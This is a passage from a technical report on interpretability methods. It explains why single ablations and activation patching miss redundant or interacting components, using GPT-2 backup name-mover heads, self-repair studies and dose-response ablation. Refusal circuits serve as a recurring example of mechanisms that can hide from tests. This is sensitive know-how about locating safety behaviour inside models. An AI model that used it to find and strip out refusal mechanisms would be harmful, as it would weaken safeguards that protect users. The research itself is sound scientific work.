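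| Structure | Score with both | Score with one | Score with neither | Loss from removing one from the intact model | Gain from restoring one to the fully ablated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one component misses the OR pair, and restoring one component misses the AND pair. The gain from restoring a component minus the loss from removing it equals the interaction, which is +1 for the OR pair, −1 for the AND pair and 0 for the separate contributors.

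Running both procedures and keeping every component that either one finds works for pairs, but it can fail for three components. Suppose heads A and B each detect a dangerous topic, head C detects a request for instructions, and the model refuses when C is active along with A or B (the third circuit in the first table). Removing A does nothing, because B is still there. Restoring A to the fully ablated model does nothing either, because C is still missing. Neither procedure finds A, and both miss B for the same reason.

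A better choice of prompts can help. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is also missing. If the altered prompt changes only "Nobel", restoring the head's output does bring it back. Similarly, an altered prompt that kept the request for instructions and changed only the topic would let a tester find A and B by restoring them. But the tester would first have to guess that topic and request are separate conditions.

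Patching and ablation can also disagree when there is no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs cases in which every single patch flips a model's decision and no single ablation does. In terms of refusal, suppose a model refuses whenever a certain total is negative. On a harmful prompt, three heads contribute −0.5 each and the rest of the model contributes +0.5, so the total is −1. On a harmless prompt, the three heads contribute +1 each and the total is 3.5. Now intervene on the harmful prompt:

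- patching in one head's value from the harmless prompt gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the model complies;
- removing one head gives −0.5, so it still refuses;
- removing all three gives 0.5, so it complies.

The contributions add, and the interaction measured on the total is zero. Patching and ablation disagree because a patch changes the total by the difference between the head's values on the two prompts, whereas an ablation removes only its current value. As Khemais points out, this disagreement looks just like self-repair, although no repair has occurred.

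### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in defining causation. On the simple version of David Lewis's 1973 account, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on this test whenever they ablate or patch a component, and that they run into its known problems.

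One of these is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it alone. If one throw is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so by the simple test neither throw was a cause. Mueller gives a neural version in which two neurons both raise the activation of a third, whose response levels off once either is active. Removing either neuron barely lowers the third's activation, so the tester concludes that neither matters.

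In pre-emption, Suzy's rock breaks the target before Billy's arrives. Philosophers often study such cases with what they call neuron diagrams. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard one in which the effect would still occur without its cause "due to the back-up neuron". Mueller classifies the backup heads of language models as a case of pre-emption.

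Mueller considers pre-emption easier to handle than overdetermination. With pre-emption, a tester can find the pre-empting component by ablating it, then keep it ablated and look for whatever takes over. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so the tester may have to search over sets of components. But ablation finds the pre-empting component only if the backup is imperfect. In the example from Gong and colleagues, removing the primary components has no effect on the output, so the tester has no starting point in that case either. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the primary component to remain visible in most cases, because backups seem to be imperfect. They cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

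Later definitions of causation fix the simple test in two ways, and both correspond to experiments on a network. One is to hold other variables at values they didn't actually have. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the example of Alice, who gets a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. If we suppose she skipped the salon, her tan depends on the trip to Rome. The equivalent for a network is to ablate one component and then test the other.

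The other fix, proposed by Joseph Halpern, is to hold some variables at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. In a network, the experimenter would freeze the backup at its output from the intact model while removing the primary component, which reveals the primary's full effect. Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination, where both rocks hit the bottle. With either fix, the experimenter has to know which variables to hold.

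Mueller raises a further problem with the simple test. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder. If survival scores 1, removing the boulder does no damage, removing the ducking does damage of 1, and removing both does none, so the interaction is −1. An AND pair has the same value, but the hiker doesn't need the boulder to survive, so a negative interaction doesn't prove serial dependence. A component that causes a problem and also triggers its correction would look harmless for the same reason, because removing it would do no damage.

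Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions often add, so each remains detectable. Mueller argues that missing even a few components could still matter, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and the misses would then hide those kinds in particular. If effects in networks come in degrees, even a redundant component should show some effect. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effects pass a threshold, so they would still miss those with small effects.

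*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees that redundancy is everywhere in neural networks, but treats it as less of a problem. It argues that every science that infers causes from interventions has to deal with overlapping causes, usually by developing suitable controls. This is a reasonable defence of the method in principle, but it doesn't help a tester estimate how many components a particular round of ablations has missed.

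### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a general formula for the gap between removing and restoring a component by patching. For a component M, a clean prompt and an altered prompt, define

loss = (clean score) − (clean run's score with M's altered activation)

gain = (altered run's score with M's clean activation) − (altered score)

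Then

loss = gain + interaction

Noising measures the loss, which is the usual basis for ranking components. Denoising measures the gain, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a pure effect because only M carries clean information in that run. Everything else that reaches the later layers stays at its altered value. They call this the bypass, and in a transformer it is never empty, because the residual stream always carries earlier outputs past the component. The interaction term measures how much M's effect depends on what the bypass carries.

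This interaction is the loss minus the gain, so it is negative for redundancy, the opposite of this report's convention for pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the opposite sign when they remove two components together. In GPT-2 small, ablating one early feed-forward layer lowers the score on a number-comparison task by 0.374, ablating another lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. They report the difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops as an interaction of +0.216.

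The interaction comes from curvature in the later layers. Suppose those layers simply square whatever they receive. On the altered prompt M and the bypass both contribute 0, and on the clean prompt M contributes 1 and the bypass 2. The four possible scores are

- both altered: 0² = 0;
- only M clean: 1² = 1;
- only the bypass clean: 2² = 4;
- both clean: 3² = 9.

The loss is 9 − 4 = 5 and the gain is 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is 4. This equals M's displacement (1) times the bypass's displacement (2) times the second derivative of the square (2). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version, in which the displacements are vectors and the second derivative becomes a matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

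|interaction| ≤ (size of M's displacement) × (size of the bypass's displacement) × (largest curvature of the later layers in that region)

The interaction is zero if the later layers are affine there (they only multiply by fixed weights and add constants), because the curvature is then zero. It is also zero if either M or the bypass is the same on both prompts.

One prediction is that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in each model by both methods and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

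| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name completion | The same names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered counterpart | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion | Different names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
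| Name completion | Different names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two name-completion results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence for the theory, because the model and task stay the same and only the altered prompt differs. The comparisons between tasks and models are harder to interpret. Rank correlation also gives every head equal weight, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the many heads that have almost no effect on a given task. In a more direct test, the researchers gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their altered values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

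Using very similar prompts shrinks the interaction partly by testing less of the mechanism, so it doesn't solve the problem. In the name-completion task, swapping the names leaves one of them repeated in both prompts, so the test shows little effect from components that detect the repetition. Some heads rank near the top with the less similar prompt but fall out of the top 26 with the more similar one.

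The theory also explains why toy models can be misleadingly easy. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can check circuit-finding methods against it. Tracr gives each variable of the program separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that tests one component at a time could do very well on these programs and still miss components in a trained model.

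### What the theory leaves open

The curvature bound is correct but hard to turn into a useful number. Khemais's *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, the companion to the single-layer theory, calculates a curvature limit for a feed-forward layer from its weights. For five small transformers, the limit was about 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. A similar limit on how strongly one attention head responds to a change in its input was typically about 170,000 times too high in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. These figures are for single layers. Covering two components several layers apart would require multiplying such limits across all the layers between them, and the paper leaves open whether the result would be useful.

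Measuring interactions within a layer cannot replace that missing calculation. Khemais measured 18 sets of components in the small transformers, each spread over at least two layers. The median contribution was 0.31 logits from effects within single layers and 0.59 logits from effects between layers. The two often partly cancelled, and the median total was 0.30 logits.

The sign of the interaction is no easier to predict, because it depends on how much of the first removal's effect reaches the later component and how that component responds. The single damages measure neither. For three pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, the interaction was between 7% and 33% of the combined size of the single damages. The interaction had the same sign as the sum of the single damages in two of the three pairs. As Khemais says, three pairs are too few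 to show whether a simple rule exists, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect one.

Theory establishes that an interaction can completely hide a component from single ablation, but not how often this happens or how large the interactions are in a trained model. Even if we know exactly how much damage ablating each of two components alone does, we have to ablate both together to find out whether the combined damage is more or less than the sum.

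## Name-completion heads in GPT-2

Researchers have rarely removed components in groups and listed what they found. The best-documented case is one of the earliest. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The paper and the model are now old, but researchers still return to this circuit because it comes with a list of backup heads that they can check new methods against.

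### The task and the circuit

The task is called indirect object identification. The right completion is Mary, the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is John, the subject. The score is Mary's logit minus John's, called the margin in the rest of this section. Over 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

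To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a variant of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the logits, and held every other attention head at its original output. Three heads clearly raise the margin: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero). These heads attend to the right name and copy it, so the researchers called them name movers. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name movers because they attend to the right name but lower its logit.

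Working backwards from the name movers, the team found nine earlier heads that together detect which name occurs twice. Four more, the S-inhibition heads, use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Including the backups described below, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

### How the backups came to light

Most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known name movers at once to check for others. They used mean ablation because they had found zero ablation too noisy, and they took the averages from the three-name sentences, one template at a time. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%.

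They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model to see which heads were now writing the answer. They kept the eight that did not already belong to another group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of these backup name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers its logit.

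The backups explain only part of the recovery. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 mainly suppresses words that earlier components are about to copy from the context. Without the name movers, there is much less to suppress, so the head stops pushing the right name down. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions after the knockout. That part involves no spare name movers and is the kind of cancellation where one component's push depends on another's.

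Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26 heads made up the complete circuit. If they did, removing any subset of them should leave the same margin whether or not the rest of the model is running. Random subsets and whole groups of heads passed this test. But a greedy search, which added heads to a subset one at a time to maximize the mismatch, found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The subsets it found mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them. The list is therefore incomplete, though it is still the closest thing the field has to a known correct answer.

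Performance in the intact model had not revealed this. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short.

The feed-forward layers, which the circuit leaves out, showed a similar pattern. Removing any one of them after the first made little difference, but removing all eleven lowered the margin to −1.1. Some of that drop may be small losses adding up.

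### The cost of removing whole groups

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured how much the damage from ablating heads together differs from the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. They used zero ablation and prompts from a single template, on which the intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
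| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A random set of the same size was roughly additive.

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The total interaction within each group is slightly negative (−0.02 and −0.07), so all of the unpredicted damage comes from removing both groups together. Removing the backups causes damage of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 once the name movers are gone. Testing group by group would have been no better here than testing head by head, since both predict about half the true damage.

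Removing all eleven heads leaves a margin of 1.27, and the model still picks the right name on 71% of prompts. Other components must also contribute to the margin, and the heads' direct contributions show how much.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

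The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so about half of the compensation comes from heads not on the backup list. This fits McDougall and colleagues' findings on the negative heads.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn the before-and-after comparison from the previous section into a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. Here the set removed first (the primary set) is the three name movers. The tester

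1. runs the intact model and saves its logits;
2. removes each candidate head alone and measures the size of the change;
3. removes the name movers together and saves the new logits as a second reference;
4. removes each candidate along with the name movers, and measures the size of the change from the second reference;
5. subtracts the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and ranks the candidates by the result.

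The size of a change is

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is a variance over the vocabulary, averaged over the prompts. Raising every logit equally counts for nothing, as it should, because that doesn't alter the model's predictions. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer either.

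The subtraction is meant to remove heads that were important all along. A head with a size of 0.50 in both conditions scores 0, while one that goes from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08. But because the method compares sizes and ignores direction, a head that switched from hurting to helping by the same amount would also score 0, even though its role had reversed.

With 141 candidates, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, a full scan took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

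Gong and colleagues scored several rankings of heads against the list of eight backups. The recovery score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Model state | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP*, an estimate of each head's effect from gradients | Intact | 0.665 |
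| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | Damaged | 0.758 |
| Pair interactions with each name mover | Both | 0.927 |
| Change in AtP* | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states accounts for most of the improvement, since it helps AtP* almost as much. Using only pair interactions also gives nearly the full improvement, so interactions among three or more heads seem to add little here.

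Ranking heads by the difference between the two sizes gave a recovery score of 0.941, but the top eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and the top twenty included about six. Ranking by the ratio put all eight in the top twenty.

### Checks on the method

This test could be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for heads that took over, which is roughly what conditional co-ablation does. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the second list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

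To test whether any sufficiently harmful ablation would expose the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. Removing those trios instead gave recovery scores of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. One of the three name movers was enough for a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the primary set cut the score to 0.74.

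The normalisation step could also make the model appear to repair itself, by scaling up everything else once a head's output is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) isolated this effect using a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where nothing else could have compensated. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its values from the intact model, the recovery score rose to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

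They also checked that the heads compensate for the removed name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads could not respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation.

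The results are weaker on whether the method picks the right eight heads. Removing its top eight along with the name movers gave margins that differed from those of the documented knockout by 0.99 on average. The difference was 1.24 for a random eight, which isn't much worse.

The backups can be partly detected in the intact model, without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93, but this requires knowing which heads are the name movers. Ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover looks like. Scores that measure each head's importance separately fail to detect the backups.

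### Results beyond this circuit

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues had to check their method against other measures. In GPT-2 small, they removed four groups of heads, with three kinds of prompt for each, and used freezing to measure how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The method's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the heads that detect duplicates).

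They then tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four heads that contributed most to continuing the repeated sequence, plus ten more chosen by a ranking method. They divided the resulting damage by the damage with ten random heads instead. Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in all eight models, with an average ratio of 6.70. AtP*, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.86.

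Single ablation had the lower average, 4.20, but most of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where conditional co-ablation scored 22.46 and single ablation 3.15. Without that model, single ablation averages 4.41 and conditional co-ablation 3.55. Single ablation also did better in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A method can score well on these tests by finding any heads that matter for the task, so the results don't show that single ablation finds backups. But a tester who only wants the most damaging set of heads can often do as well with single ablation, without the extra runs.

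### The same heads one by one

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same circuit at the level of individual heads. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences and ablated a head by replacing its value with the one it had on a matching sentence with three unrelated names.

Restoring head 9.9 alone to the altered run raises the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head does. Removing it alone from the clean run lowers the margin by just 0.29, which ranks it 12th of 144 heads by removal. The difference is larger for name mover 9.6, which ranks second by restoration but 142nd by removal. Removing it raises the margin by 0.47, which makes it look harmful.

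Restoration misses some heads that removal finds. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoration. They depend on other heads to use their output, and in the altered run those other heads lack the inputs they need.

Ranking heads by how much removing each one lowers the margin puts 19 of the 26 circuit heads in the top 26. Four of the seven missed heads are at the very bottom because removing them raises the margin, and ranking by the size of the effect would catch them. The other three (10.2, 11.9 and 9.0) are backups, and removing any one of them changes the margin by about 0.05 or less. This ranking misses fairly few heads, but the answer key is incomplete and may leave out heads that are hard to find.

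Vaidyanathan and colleagues then removed each backup head together with the three name movers. A positive interaction means that the backup matters more once the name movers are gone.

| Backup | Behaviour in the intact model | Damage when removed alone | Damage once the name movers are gone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
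| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | Prefers the wrong name | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| 9.7 | Writes against the wrong name's second mention | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that look most like spare name movers show almost no interaction with the name movers. The eight interactions add up to 1.06. More than half of that comes from head 11.2, which hurts the intact model but helps the damaged one, and another quarter comes from head 10.2. Someone who looked for backups by searching for copies of the name movers would therefore have picked mostly the wrong heads.

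Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested pairs elsewhere in the circuit. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-detecting head had negative interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected for heads that work in series. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions, but not because the heads are redundant. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62, because 10.7 depends on the same information as the name movers.

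Removing all 144 heads lowers the margin by 3.68, while removing only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The smaller ablation did more damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and removing them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name, so removing them too recovers about 1.08. A tester therefore can't assume that a large joint ablation gives an upper limit on the damage from a smaller one.

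### Why the two studies differ

Both studies find a large positive interaction between the name movers and the backups as a group, but they differ on how well each backup head fits that label. Gong and colleagues treat the eight as a single backup branch, whereas the head-level results suggest that two or three of them produce most of the backup effect.

The ablation method seems unlikely to explain the two teams' different results, although one used zero ablation and the other resampled from three-name sentences. When Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four kinds of replacement, the recovery score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, and it was 0.961 with resampling. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also treats these replacements as different doses of one intervention. On that view, changing the method should affect the size of a response more than which heads respond.

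This makes the ablation method unlikely to explain the whole difference, but doesn't rule it out. Gong and colleagues drew their resampled values from any position in ordinary two-name prompts, so a replacement could still carry information about a repeated name. A score for the whole list can also stay high even if a few heads on it do nothing. Settling the question would require measuring the eight interactions in the table above with both kinds of replacement on the same prompts.

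The choice of measure probably matters more. Wang and colleagues labelled heads by their direct effect on the logits after the knockout. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of removing a head, which includes the response of every later head. A head such as 10.10 could have a larger direct effect after the knockout but no larger total effect, if heads in layer 11 make up for its removal. Gong and colleagues' ranking uses a third measure, the change across the whole vocabulary, which can grow even if the margin between the two names does not.

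### What one small model can show

This circuit shows that hidden interactions occur in networks even when nobody designed them, and that they can double the damage from a joint ablation. It also shows that real backups are much messier than a set of identical spares.

We can't infer from this task how common such interactions are. Researchers chose it because it was easy to understand, and they studied it on sentences that all have nearly the same form. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to preserve perfectly redundant parts, but parts can easily look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads that both copy names in this task may have different functions in ordinary text.

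It is also unclear how far the findings carry over to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these didn't attend to either name. They suspected that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McDougall and colleagues later found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least one self-repair mechanism doesn't depend on it.

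## Interactions in other tasks and models

The name-completion circuit covers one task in one small model, so it can't show how often interactions occur or how large they usually are. Much of the early evidence from other models concerns self-repair, which researchers can measure by ablating one component at a time.

### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts each asked for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer by swapping in its output from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect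 was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also harms any later layer that uses its output.

Two kinds of response explained the difference. In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer raise the answer's logit more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for these responses to occur.

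McGrath and colleagues didn't ablate pairs of layers, so they didn't measure interactions directly. In a simple case, though, self-repair and interaction are the same number. Suppose component A adds a to the logit, a later component B adds b, and B adds c more once A is gone. Removing A costs a − c, removing B costs b, and removing both costs a + b. The interaction is

(a + b) − (a − c) − b = c

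If A has a direct effect of 1.0 and other components repair 70% of its loss, removing A alone would do damage of only 0.3, and A would have an interaction of 0.7 with those components. The arithmetic is the same if B was suppressing the answer and suppresses it less once A is removed. In a real network, the interaction only approximately equals the amount repaired, because removing the repairing components also disturbs everything after them.

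Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs for single attention heads and on ordinary text. They resample-ablated heads in models from several families, including Llama-7B, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found some self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

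The amount of repair varied too much between tokens for a single percentage to describe it. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes later components overcorrected and improved the prediction. By a measure that Rushing and Nanda treat as rough, the final normalisation step made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally erase some of the head's output. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, but it was often a different neuron on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens. A list of backups from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another.

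Rushing and Nanda still expect single ablation to find the main parts of a circuit because importance is heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering a great deal and most hardly at all. For example, if the important heads have direct effects near 1.0 and the typical head has 0.01, repair of 70% would cut the important heads' effects to about 0.3, still thirty times the typical value.

This is a good argument about components that are already active, and it fits the name-completion circuit, where ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone puts 19 of the circuit's 26 heads in the top 26. It doesn't cover a backup that has no direct effect in the intact model, because that component isn't in the heavy tail. Rushing and Nanda also concede that the cutoff may misclassify borderline components. They add that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and a set of harmful requests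 is often fairly narrow.

### Compensation as a matter of dose

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the component that seems to compensate was already responding to the ablated one in fixed proportion, and the ablation only exposes this.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

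Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the twin, with midpoint m. Instead of deleting the neuron, the experimenter sets its activation to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the twin's value. Ordinary ablations also land somewhere on this scale, but nobody chooses where. If the two activations are 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. If they are 6 and 5, the same zero ablation gives −11, far outside anything the later layers normally receive.

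At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of other small units further along, such as single neurons, which they call directions. A direction's contribution E is the amount by which the right verdict's lead falls when the experimenter replaces the direction's activation with its value on the twin statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of direction r roughly follows a straight line:

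E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r measures how strongly the core drives r. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the core's signal, and directions with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on.

A backup component that activates only when the core fails would give a curve that is flat at first and then rises, not a straight line. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

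Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, comprising 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The evidence for a straight line comes mainly from the two extra doses rather than from this count. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve could also have passed the test. An abrupt switch fits the results much less well.

A component can have a fixed slope without contributing visibly to the intact model. Some directions on the list had no effect until the experimenters changed the core. The dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues behaves the same way. Its contribution is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the strength of the primary components, so it rises linearly from zero as q falls. Halving the strength of the primary components would reveal half of the backup's full effect.

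### Predicting an interaction from small doses and weights

The straight line also gives the interaction between the core and r. Ablating r in the intact model costs E_r(1), and ablating it with the core at dose λ costs E_r(λ). The difference is

I(core, r) = E_r(λ) − E_r(1) = −γ_r(1 − λ)

This is positive for counterweights and negative for relays. It differs slightly from the usual interaction because r's replacement value also changes with the dose. Suppose r contributes −2.0 in the intact model and −1.0 at a dose of 0.5. The slope is −2.0, so the predicted interaction is +2.0 at a dose of 0 and +4.0 at a dose of −1.

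Ahmad and colleagues tracked one counterweight in each model through doses well past −1. In Llama, its contribution rose from −0.10 to +0.25, a change equal to 4.5% of the intact model's total effect on the verdict. In Qwen, it rose from −5.7 to +8.7, or 77% of the total. Both were featured examples. The responses level off beyond −1, so a line fitted to small doses would overestimate the interaction from a drastic ablation.

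Small doses still require a joint test for each pair, but the weights can help a tester choose which pairs to test. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the direction in which r reads from it. The slope tended to be steeper when the two directions matched more closely, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. A tester could calculate this match for many pairs without running the model, then run joint ablations only on the best matches.

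However, the match doesn't predict the sign of the interaction. It also tracks r's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, so it may succeed partly by picking out directions that matter regardless of the interaction.

Dosing one component at a time can mislead in the same way as ablating one at a time. In models with two core neurons, changing both moved the other directions further than changing either one alone. At low doses, the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the untouched core neuron, which still carries the signal when the experimenter changes only the other one.

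Their account is based mostly on one task, in which they read the verdict from a single token. They also chose the 81 directions because the weights linked them to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Nobody knows whether the same lines would appear in refusals, which develop over many tokens.

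### Sorting with tiny transformers

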